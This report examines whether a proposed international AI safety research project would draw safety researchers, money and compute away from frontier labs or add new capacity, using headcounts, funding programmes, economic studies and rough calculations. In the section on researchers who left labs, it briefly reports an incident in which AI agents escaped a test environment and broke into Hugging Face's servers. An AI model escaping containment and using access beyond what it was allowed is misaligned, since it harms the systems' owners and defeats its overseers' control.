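# Would an international AI safety research project draw talent and resources from AI labs?

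## The proposed project and the worry about it

The AI Safety Project is an international research organisation that has been proposed but not built. It would study how to make advanced AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes it as one of four bodies that governments, companies and civil society might set up to deal with AI across borders.

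The models that such a project would study belong mostly to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs employ their own safety researchers, who test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them act as their developers intend, and design protections against misuse. A large new publicly funded centre would want to hire some of these researchers, and safety work at the labs might suffer as a result. This report calls that loss diversion. The centre might also bring in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, a gain this report calls added capacity. Ho and colleagues raised both possibilities and did not choose between them.

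### What the Project would be

The Project is modeled on two very large scientific collaborations, CERN and ITER. European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to pool expertise and money for research that, as the London policy institute Chatham House puts it, lay beyond the means of any single country. In ITER, the European Union, the United States, China, Russia and others are building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France.

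Ho and colleagues wanted to pool resources in the same way for AI safety. Their Project would have a great deal of computing power, a staff of engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that own them. It would recruit "the world's leading experts in AI, AI safety and other relevant fields". They would measure what models can do and how reliably they behave, develop training methods that reduce risky behaviour, and study safe ways to use models, including security, monitoring and accident response.

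CERN and ITER belong to governments, but the Project need not, and the paper recommends drawing on companies and civil society as well. Because countries see the risks of AI differently, the paper expects the founders to be a few that already take those risks seriously: the US and UK governments, the labs and civil society groups. Membership would widen later so that more countries would recognise and use the results. The labs would therefore be both founders of the Project and employers it recruits from.

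The project would aim to speed up safety research by giving it more scale, more resources and better coordination. The economic argument for it is that a method for making AI safer is a public good. Everyone benefits from it regardless of who paid, so each company and country has reason to pay too little. A shared project would let them contribute jointly.

The paper's most important claim about talent is that researchers, "including those who would not otherwise be working on AI safety", could come for the Project's international standing and then do more there because of its computers, engineers and model access. The word "including" implies that some recruits would be new to the field and others would already be in it, but the paper doesn't estimate the proportions. The Project also plans to hire leading experts in AI safety, who by definition already work on safety somewhere.

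### Two reasons to keep safety research at the labs

Ho and colleagues list the loss of lab researchers first among the Project's risks, under the heading "Pulling safety research away from frontier developers". They say that safety research may go best close to AI development, because researchers there better understand the systems they are trying to make safe and the processes that produce them, and that labs need enough safety expertise in-house.

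The paper puts these worries in one sentence, but they are different. One is that research will suffer if it is done away from model development, and the other is that companies will lack the in-house expertise they need when they train or release a model. Either problem could occur without the other. The Project might produce excellent research that a depleted lab had nobody to apply, or the labs might keep plenty of competent safety staff while the research got worse.

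The paper words the worry cautiously throughout ("It is possible that...") and presents no evidence on how much proximity helps. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was an OpenAI contractor. These five were well placed to know how lab safety teams work, but their employers also stood to lose staff.

They suggest two solutions. One is to offer lab researchers advisory roles or dual appointments, in which they would hold a post in the Project while keeping their job at the lab. This partly addresses both worries, because someone who spends two days a week at the Project stays close to the models and is still available to advise the lab. The lab does still give up those two days of the researcher's time.

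The authors also think the risk may shrink if the *practice* of AI safety "becomes institutionalized and separated from research and development". They don't elaborate, but a plausible reading is that labs would come to employ people who apply established tests and safeguards as routine work, much as hospitals employ infection-control nurses who do no research in microbiology. Safety research could then move elsewhere without leaving the labs short of expertise. But this would do little for researchers who need to be near the systems they study, and it assumes that safety methods are settled enough to become routine.

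The other difficulty the paper raises is model access. The Project's staff need to study advanced models to do useful work, but people with that access might copy a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it does), use its outputs to imitate it, or work out how to build a similar model. Labs have strong commercial reasons to refuse, and a leak could also spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues propose restricting membership, keeping information in separate compartments, and granting only as much access as each piece of research needs. Researchers can design tests for dangerous abilities with an API, which lets outsiders send a model queries and receive its answers. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a model, requires the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models.

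A safety researcher who leaves a lab for the Project loses the access to models that came with the job, and will get less done if the Project cannot replace it. How much less depends on the work. Someone who designs tests that run through an API might hardly be affected, while someone who studies how a lab's newest model changes during training might have to give up the subject. Poor access would also make the Project less attractive to newcomers, because access is one of the things it is supposed to offer them. Restricting membership for security reduces the pool of people the Project can hire.

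"International Institutions for Advanced AI" says it "remains to be seen" whether a Safety Project would be the most effective way to make progress, given the problems of access and of dividing experts between the Project and the labs. Its summary is slightly more doubtful, saying that diverting researchers from frontier labs "may not be worthwhile". The paper does describe Britain's plan for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute, as a possible start.

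### Whom a "CERN for AI" would hire

The comparison with CERN is older than the Safety Project. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) says the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first made it publicly at a summit in Geneva in 2017. Since then, people have applied the label "CERN for AI" to plans that share little except size and public purpose. These plans would hire quite different staff, so the worry about lab safety teams applies to some much more than others.

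The worry applies most to a centre devoted only to safety, like the one Ho and colleagues describe, because its core staff would be safety specialists, many of whom already work at the labs. As of December 2026, no group of countries has set up such a centre on the scale Ho and colleagues had in mind.

A shared computing facility would need far fewer researchers. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, has promoted one version since 2018, which its *CERN for AI* describes as publicly owned computing infrastructure with research alongside it. Running data centres takes engineers and technicians, and the researchers who use the machines can stay where they are. Much of what the European Union has started is of this kind. In July 2026 it invited bids for seven large computing sites for training AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*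 (2026). It also has RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, presented as a future CERN for AI in *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025). RAISE began in November 2025 with €107 million for a pilot, and the plans include €75 million for training AI talent, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). A related EU funding call, described in the EU's research project database, CORDIS, would pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers across existing institutes, which would train people more than it would draw them away from labs.

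RAISE also shows that a frontier lab can contribute resources to a public body without anyone changing jobs. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral and several others pledged contributions to it. These can be access to models, computing capacity, data or training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The pledges support AI for science in general, so they are weak evidence of how much a lab would give to a project that examined the lab's own models for faults.

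A European lab that builds its own models is a much bigger undertaking. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, asks for €35 billion over three years to build "trustworthy AI" in Europe, under leaders who can attract top talent quickly. Such a lab would compete with the frontier labs for nearly every kind of AI researcher, most of whom do not work on safety. If it mainly hired people who make models more capable, the frontier labs' safety teams might lose very few people. CFG also bases its plan on the methods of ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme managers pay outside teams to work on a problem. Researchers can receive such funding without leaving their current employer.

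On 2 December 2026, seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched a somewhat similar project, a non-profit research lab called the European Future AI Initiative. It starts with more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners have committed over five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The member countries also plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year, roughly what 11,000 AI chips would supply running day and night. The lab should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The launch announcement mentions anchoring "top-tier AI talent in Europe", open science and new start-ups. The lab is therefore an effort to move talent, but its stated aim is technological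 sovereignty. It will provide some evidence on whether a public lab can recruit at this level, and weaker evidence on what happens to safety teams. Separately, the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) offers to fund one project to train a frontier model.

Some of the idea's European supporters think these efforts are too scattered. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Holger Hoos, an AI professor at Aachen, and his colleague Morten Irgens want talent and machines together in one pan-European centre and warn against diluting the CERN model. A single site would be closest to the real CERN, but it would also be more likely to draw staff from elsewhere, because people would have to leave their current posts to join it, while a network would let them stay.

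The most ambitious plans would merge the leading efforts. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian development programme, though he is "not totally sure" that this is the right plan. A scheme published by the Future of Life Institute (2024) goes further on one point by concentrating the training of frontier models in one facility, with a separate agency to monitor computing power elsewhere. A full merger would largely remove the worry about diversion, because the safety researchers would move together with the models and the people who build them, but the labs would have to agree to it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came close to the idea at Davos in January 2026, in remarks reproduced in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Asked whether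 he would support a pause if every other company joined, he answered "I think so", and said he had always hoped that developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached human-level AI. There is no sign yet of companies combining in this way.

People keep applying the CERN label to new proposals. In September 2026, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) used it in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* to call for an institutional response by scientists to AI's results in mathematics. His proposal has almost nothing to do with lab safety teams.

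### Counting gains and losses

Ho and colleagues do not quantify their worry. The following calculation is this report's own and is deliberately rough, but it shows what information an estimate would require.

Suppose the project hires *H* people. A fraction *a* of them come from safety teams at the labs, and suppose for now that the rest are new to safety. The labs fill a fraction *b* of the vacated posts with researchers who are also new to safety. A year of work in the project is worth *q* years of work in a lab, so if *q* = 1, a person achieves the same amount in either place.

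Each year the project then produces H × q lab researcher-years of safety work. The labs lose H × a people and replace H × a × b of them, so they are down by H × a × (1 − b). Subtracting the loss from the gain leaves

**net change = H × [q − a(1 − b)]**

The table works this out for a project of 200 people. The values are invented for illustration.

| Case | a | b | q | Working | Net change per year |
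|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fifths from labs, half of them replaced | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 200 × (0.7 − 0.2) | +100 |
| Everyone from labs, nobody replaced | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 200 × (0.7 − 1) | −60 |
| Everyone from labs, half of them replaced | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 200 × (0.7 − 0.5) | +40 |
| Two-fifths from labs, half replaced, poor model access | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 200 × (0.2 − 0.2) | 0 |

The project adds to the world's safety work whenever q is larger than a(1 − b). With q at 0.7, this condition is fairly easy to meet. Even a project staffed entirely from the labs would add to safety work if the labs replaced half of the people who left. It would do harm only if it took most of its staff from the labs and the labs replaced few of them. In the last row, hiring is the same as in the first row, but q has dropped to 0.2, as it might if the labs refused to open their models, and the gain disappears.

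This calculation overstates the project's gain in at least two ways. Some recruits would come from universities and non-profit groups where they already work on safety, and the loss of that work must be subtracted too. If 60 of the 200 people in the first row came from such places, nobody replaced them, and a year of each person's work there had also been worth 0.7 of a lab year, the gain would fall from 100 to 58. The calculation also treats a replacement as equal to the person who left, but that is unlikely to be true in the first year or two.

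It also treats all researcher-years as interchangeable, contrary to the in-house worry. If a lab loses the only three people who understand a safeguard, it loses more than three researcher-years, whatever the project gains.

Still, most of the disagreement is about the three unknowns. People who fear diversion expect the project to hire heavily from the labs (large a), the labs to struggle to find replacements (small b), and research to suffer from the distance (small q). People who expect added capacity think that the labs would supply a minority of the staff and could refill their posts. They also think that good access would keep q close to 1, or push it higher if open publication let every lab use the results.

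## The case that it would weaken safety work at the labs

### A small field with few senior people

The concern that an international project would draw talent from the labs is based on how few people work on technical AI safety. In September 2025, about 620 people did so full-time at 68 organisations worldwide, including about 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. These are rough estimates from the organisations' websites and, for the labs, from their published research. They are probably too low, because they miss many Chinese groups and university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. They may also undercount the organisations they include. The estimate for one Berkeley centre was 10 people, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. The total had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would reach 750 to 800 by December 2026.

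The lab figures are the least reliable. Olson (2026) made a separate rough estimate for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she put the total at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with only 15 in the September 2025 estimate. The two estimates probably count different work as "safety", and Mentat complains that the column's figure has no clear definition.

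If the Project hired 80 safety researchers from the labs, it would take about a fifth of the people in Olson's count, but nearly all of those in the earlier count. Nobody has published a reliable headcount for 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field.

Experienced people are even scarcer. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that the main bottleneck in technical work is a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, so organisations look for people who can set their own research direction and need little supervision. A project seeking the world's leading experts would approach these people first.

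The shortage is much less severe among junior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of jobs in the September 2025 count. Many other researchers have done some safety work without joining a safety organisation. About 8% of the papers that ICLR and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, accepted in 2026 were about safety, up from 0.3% at the leading conferences in 2019. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. (A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the shares are approximate.) A lab could probably replace a junior researcher within months, but replacing a team's leader would be harder.

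### What new public money does to pay

Most research spending goes on salaries. When a government spends more on research and the number of trained researchers cannot grow quickly, employers compete for the same people, and part of the new money raises pay instead of buying more research. Companies that receive no public money also have to match the higher pay, so some will employ fewer researchers.

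Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in US data on scientists' wages from the Current Population Survey. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculated that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50% too high because they ignore this rise in pay. He also concluded that government funding directly crowds out private research by making researchers more expensive for everyone.

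The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when their pay rises by 1%. If total spending on researchers rises by *g* per cent and the elasticity is *e*, then approximately:

**rise in pay = g / (1 + e) per cent**

**rise in number of researchers = g × e / (1 + e) per cent**

Suppose the labs employ 100 safety researchers on a fixed budget, and a new project adds 10% to total spending. With a supply elasticity of 0.25, pay rises by about 8% and the number of researchers by about 2%. The project can afford about nine researchers, but the labs can now afford only 93, so roughly seven of the nine have in effect come from the labs. With an elasticity of 3, pay rises by only about 2.5%, the project gets nearly ten researchers, and the labs lose two or three.

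Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI safety. It is presumably high for juniors, since many want to enter the field, and low for senior researchers, who need years of experience. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, thinks the supply of researchers in general is unlikely to be completely fixed, particularly when a country admits immigrants, but that it can be hard to expand in the short run. He also warns that studies comparing individual firms may miss this constraint, because a rise in pay that affects every firm doesn't show up in the comparison.

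Later research on public funding is more encouraging than Goolsbee's. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied 26 industries in the OECD's mostly rich member countries over 23 years. To isolate the effect of government funding, they used changes in defence budgets, which depend more on wars and elections than on any industry's research prospects. When government funding of an industry's research rose by 10%, its companies increased their own research spending by 5 to 6%.

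That is the opposite of crowding out, but spending can also rise because researchers are paid more. Moretti and colleagues found that, in simple correlations, the number of research workers rose by more than their average pay, which suggests that people moved in from other industries or countries. Most of their causal estimates for jobs and pay were too imprecise to confirm this pattern.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) found in *The Returns to Government R&D* that increases in American nondefence research budgets since the Second World War led to more researchers and more science doctorates. Companies' own research spending also rose slightly. The effect on productivity became clear only after eight to fifteen years. Public money seems to enlarge the research workforce eventually, but that may not help a lab that loses half a team this year.

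*The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about twenty years of such work. Older studies usually found crowding out, while more recent ones tend to find that public money encourages private research. One exception Fornaro describes is a comparison of OECD countries, which found that subsidies raised research spending substantially but research employment by much less. This pattern fits Goolsbee's account.

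Most of this literature is about governments paying companies to do research, though, which gives those companies more money to keep their staff, whereas the Project would compete with the labs for staff. A closer parallel in Fornaro's review is the network of public agricultural research centres that Brazil built from the 1970s onward, which added research on Brazilian soils and crops without reducing the work of other institutions. The parallel is limited, however, because the centres probably had nothing like the frontier labs to recruit from.

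The labs could also keep researchers by paying them more. In the invented case above, they lost researchers because their budget was fixed, but real labs can raise theirs. If they outbid the Project for the people they most want to keep, they would spend more but lose hardly any staff. The Project would then recruit more from universities and non-profit groups, which cannot match such offers and would lose researchers instead. Higher pay will not keep everyone, since some researchers may prefer a public institution because it is public.

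### Working close to the models

Even if the labs could refill every post, the people who left might achieve less elsewhere. A researcher inside a lab can follow a model's training, compare saved copies from different stages, and find out when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. She can then ask for a change in the training data and see whether it helps. She can also work with models months before release and object before the company has made its decision. An outsider who queries a finished model may discover the same behaviour but will find it harder to identify the cause.

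The interviews by MATS Research give this argument some support, mostly for the frontier lab staff who build safety methods into the models that customers use, rather than those who explore new methods. This work involves reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, getting facts right or following instructions. MATS Research says it "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". It also reports that labs fill such posts mainly with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

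This makes the proximity argument stronger for the builders and weaker for everyone else. The Project would mainly want researchers who explore new methods, and much of their work needs less contact with a lab's production systems. The builders would have less reason to leave, since the Project would have no commercial product for them to work on. A lab could lose several well-known researchers and still have the people who put safeguards into its models. But it would have fewer researchers to invent the next safeguard or notice that an existing one had stopped working. The evidence is thin either way. MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, and it did not measure how much more a researcher achieves inside a lab.

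Working outside the labs also has advantages. Employees of one lab usually can't examine another's unreleased models, but the Project could compare models from several companies if its agreements allowed it. Its staff would have no financial interest in a release going ahead. Although they would lose their place in a lab's internal discussions, a company can overrule its own safety researchers, and it may find a critical report from an international body harder to ignore. These advantages depend on the Project seeing models before release.

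### Whether the labs would do less themselves

A shared project might also give the labs less reason to do safety research. If the Project gave away good methods for making models safer, a company could adopt them and cut its own research budget. Safety work at the labs would then shrink even if no one moved to the Project. This would be a further loss, not included in the previous section's calculation of gains and losses.

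How far a lab would cut its own safety research depends on why it does that research. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper on when companies should publish their models, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) favour secure collaborations as a less risky alternative to publishing the most capable models. But they warn that developers may not voluntarily adopt standards for assessing risks and sharing models, and they want governments to enforce such standards through liability law, licences or fines. A lab legally required to test its models would still have to do so after joining an international project. But a lab that does safety work mainly for its reputation might find that joining the Project serves that purpose more cheaply.

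Nothing since 2023 directly tests whether the Project would weaken safety work at the labs, because nobody has built it. The studies of public research funding are mild evidence that it wouldn't, since companies mostly responded to government research by doing more of their own. But those companies expected to profit from their research, and the temptation to leave the work to others is stronger for a public good such as safety research. If Olson's estimate is even roughly right, the labs already devote a small share of their staff to safety without any such project to rely on.

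A lab has to do some safety work itself. A general method for detecting deception in a model could come from anywhere, but someone at the lab still has to adapt it to each new model and check that it works. A lab might cut back on general research while keeping, or even increasing, this applied work. That could be a reasonable division of labour for the world as a whole, provided the Project's research was at least as good as what the lab gave up.

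### Money, chips and staff time

The worry that the Project would draw money from the labs looks weaker than the worry that it would draw people. CFG's proposed lab would cost €35 billion over three years, and a project confined to safety research would need less. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic alone had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about twenty times CFG's figure, although the commitments may run for much longer than three years. Salaries would be small by comparison, since paying 200 people $1 million each would cost the Project $200 million a year.

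Government money for the Project would not normally come out of the labs' budgets, but the labs' own contributions as founders would. A lab might pay its share from its safety team's budget, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

The Project and the labs could compete for chips if manufacturers could not supply every buyer. But the computing time planned for the European Future AI Initiative, equivalent to about 11,000 chips, is small compared with what hundreds of billions of dollars can buy. A public project of that size is more likely to run short of chips itself than to leave the labs short. The greater risk is that a lab would lend the Project computing time that its own safety researchers would otherwise have used, which would leave the total available for safety unchanged.

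Staff time is probably the lab resource most open to competition. When outsiders study an unreleased model, someone at the lab has to set up their access, check its security and explain how the model behaves. The lab's own safety researchers are often the people best able to do this. If every ten of the Project's researchers took up the time of one lab employee, a project of 200 would occupy 20 people, or about one in twenty of those in Olson's count, without any of them changing jobs.

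Labs already give some of their researchers' time to outside work. Google DeepMind staff have helped write 107 safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, but DeepMind appears to have led only 42 of them. The labs presumably benefit from this work, for example by getting results they can use and a chance to assess potential hires. A project could also reduce the burden on lab staff by paying for dedicated support engineers at each lab, but those engineers would need time to learn the systems, and at first the same busy staff would have to teach them.

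### When AI systems do more of the research

Automation is changing which of these resources is scarce. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and AI agents now write entire software features for them. Senior engineers get much more out of these tools than juniors, because they recognise and correct badly designed code that juniors often accept. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to study.

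AI agents can take over some of the routine work of people who leave a lab, so a smaller team may manage. But agents also let an experienced researcher direct far more work, which makes a promising newcomer a poorer substitute. Losing a few experienced researchers could therefore do more damage than one would expect from the number who leave.

Where those people work also matters more. Suppose a senior researcher can keep 50 agents running experiments at a lab, but only 10 on the Project's computing budget. With the same judgement, she would get much less done at the Project. Lab staff have better agents too, because they can use new models before anyone outside the company.

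The Project could, on the other hand, do much with a small staff if it had enough computing power. It might need 20 senior researchers instead of the 200 people it would once have needed, but those 20 would be among the hardest people in the field to replace. Governments could close some of the gap with the labs by buying chips and paying for commercial models. The Project's researchers would still have the same tools as their former colleagues only if the labs agreed to share the models they don't sell.

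## The case that it would add capacity

The labs would lose no safety work if the Project hired people who would not otherwise do safety research at a lab. The case for added capacity starts with two such groups, newcomers from other fields and researchers who have already left the labs. Supporters of the Project can also argue that lab researchers would achieve more in a shared project, or could join it without giving up their jobs.

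### Newcomers to safety research

If safety research is a public good, companies can be expected to spend too little on the parts that help everyone. The labs' joint spending fits that prediction. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic partners, set up the AI Safety Fund to support outside research. The fund totaled a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The labs spend far more on safety internally, but each keeps more of the benefit from that work.

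New money brings in newcomers only if capable people want to do the work. The best evidence that they do comes from the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the fund, and governments, companies and philanthropists pay for it. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that the field's largest philanthropic funder had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

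By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 of the applications, about one in 13, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant was roughly £450,000, and the winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

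Many of the winners come from outside the usual safety organisations, from fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict. These researchers can do the work from their universities, so AI labs don't have to lose staff to it.

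Not all of the 60 grants add people, though. One went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, whose staff would have worked on safety anyway. UK AISI has not said how many grantees are new to the subject, and some academics may have relabelled work they had already started. Nobody outside the fund knows how many of the roughly 740 rejected applications were good. Another UK AISI programme, on protecting infrastructure and other systems society depends on, drew over 300 applications for 20 grants, according to *Strengthening AI resilience*. Interest clearly exceeds the money available, but the number of applicants is only an upper limit on the number of useful researchers.

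A permanent institution could offer economists and physicists a career in AI safety, whereas a fund can stop. The Alignment Project can bring them in without asking them to move, so a sceptic could say that it makes a new centre unnecessary. But although the British government promised a second round for summer 2026, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, while promising other academic grants. An economist whose grant runs out may well go back to her old subject.

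An international project could also give independent researchers more computing power. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on large-scale science and AI safety, describes them as mostly limited to models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Scientists in other fields have little reason to take up safety, because they have to publish in their own disciplines to advance. A centre like CERN, where theorists and experimentalists from several fields work together, might change that. But the essay describes universities as unlikely to mobilise in this way soon, and recommends many small collaborations first. It also notes that American physicists in other specialities testified in the 1990s against a giant particle accelerator, which the government cancelled, because they expected it to leave their own field short of money. A large safety centre could likewise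 absorb grants that now support small groups.

MATS, the training fellowship whose interviews with employers showed a shortage of senior researchers, received 461 applications for its summer 2023 programme and accepted about 15%, according to the Longterm Wiki. That programme had 60 fellows. The summer 2026 programme was planned for 120, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and MATS has since moved to three programmes a year.

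MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier announcement, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, reported that more than 200 alumni worked at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI and the research institute RAND, but did not count the labs separately. These figures suggest that most people who train for safety work go on to do it, which seems to favour the Project. But they also mean that most alumni already have safety jobs, so hiring them would take them from other employers.

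The added capacity would have to come from the remaining quarter and from applicants MATS rejected. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* puts the number of people who had been through the programme by early 2026 at about 446, so a quarter is only about 110, and some of them may be finishing degrees. There must be far more rejected applicants, but nobody has published an estimate of how many could do good research with a salary and a supervisor.

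Supervisors would be harder to find than newcomers. MATS planned for 100 mentors in summer 2026, up from 15 three years earlier, and several of its mentors work at the labs. Mentors give only part of their time, but a project staffed mainly by newcomers would need a lot of supervision, and it would have to come from the same senior people the labs are eager to keep.

### People who have left the labs

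Some experienced researchers no longer want to work at a frontier lab, or no longer can. The Project could hire them without taking anything more from the labs.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years doing research at the two companies (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

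Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). If someone with his experience moved to the Project, it would be a clear case of added capacity, because safety research would gain a person who knows how labs train models and no safety team would lose one. This case is hypothetical. Coxon objected to companies racing each other, which a research centre would not stop, and he may not want to do safety research at all.

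Safety staff also leave AI labs. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of AI safety according to *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026), resigned in February 2026 because he could not reconcile the work with his values. OpenAI has closed three safety-related teams since 2024, by The Next Web's count. It closed the first, the Superalignment team, just after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI had promised that team 20% of its computing power.

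People who leave AI labs are hard to count as a gain, because experienced people have other offers, including from non-profit groups and government institutes. After leaving, Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own AI company. The Project would add only the difference between what such people did there and what they would have done elsewhere. That difference might be large for someone about to leave the field and close to zero for someone choosing between two safety jobs.

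OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public in October 2026, is a more contested case. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

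OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

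The researchers reject this account. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, but nobody outside the company can yet say whose account is right.

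Whatever the reason, three experienced researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, became available at once. Their careers, described in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also suggest that researchers move both ways between labs and outside organisations. Wang led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a non-profit, before joining OpenAI. A researcher who goes to a public project may therefore later return to a lab with wider experience, in which case the lab's loss would be temporary.

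But hiring people who left labs after disputes could create trouble for the Project, because it would depend on the labs for access to models. A lab that had dismissed someone for mishandling confidential information, fairly or not, would be reluctant to let the same person study its unreleased systems.

### Getting more from the same researchers

Even a researcher who would otherwise have stayed at a lab might do more good in the Project. Brundage points out that the best safety research engineer now helps only one company's project, which may not be the most advanced one. If she worked for all the companies, every lab could use her methods.

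In the earlier calculation, this would raise *q*, the value of a year's work in the Project compared with a year in a lab. Suppose four labs could use a new safeguard. A year's work on it is worth 1 to the lab that invents it, and would be worth 0.6 to each of the others because they would have to adapt the method to their own models. If the inventor keeps the method secret, the year is worth 1 in total. Now suppose the Project does the work instead, and is 30% less productive because it is further from the models, but gives the result to all four labs. Each lab gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That makes *q* 4 × 0.42 = 1.68, so the move is worthwhile even if the lab never replaces her.

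This assumes that labs keep their safety work to themselves, but they publish much of it. If the inventing lab published everything, its year of work would be worth 1 + (3 × 0.6) = 2.8 to the four labs together, and *q* would fall to 0.6. With these hypothetical numbers, the Project comes out ahead only if labs share less than about 38% of their safety work.

The true share is unknown. Researchers from rival labs sometimes write together. For example, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues started a cross-industry paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Labs have more reason to hold back work that would reveal how they train their models, but an outside project would also find that work hardest to do. Sharing therefore helps most with research that is general enough to do elsewhere but that a lab has kept private for commercial reasons.

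Brundage's own plan would pool AI development as well as safety research. One of his main reasons is that a single project far ahead of its rivals could slow down when necessary. A project confined to safety would not bring that benefit, because the labs would go on competing as before.

The effect of a move also depends on how easily each employer could do without the person. A lab with dozens of people in similar roles can carry on without one of them, whereas a public body without a research director may do much less. This argument is persuasive for the Project's first 10 or 20 senior posts, but not for a staff of 200, most of whom would also be doing jobs similar to their colleagues'. It is also weaker when the person leaving a lab is the only one there who understands a safeguard.

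### Working for the Project without leaving a lab

CERN largely avoids taking people from their employers. It has fewer than 3,000 staff, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines. Universities and research institutes around the world still employ and pay these visitors. Many come to Geneva for short periods and analyse the data at home.

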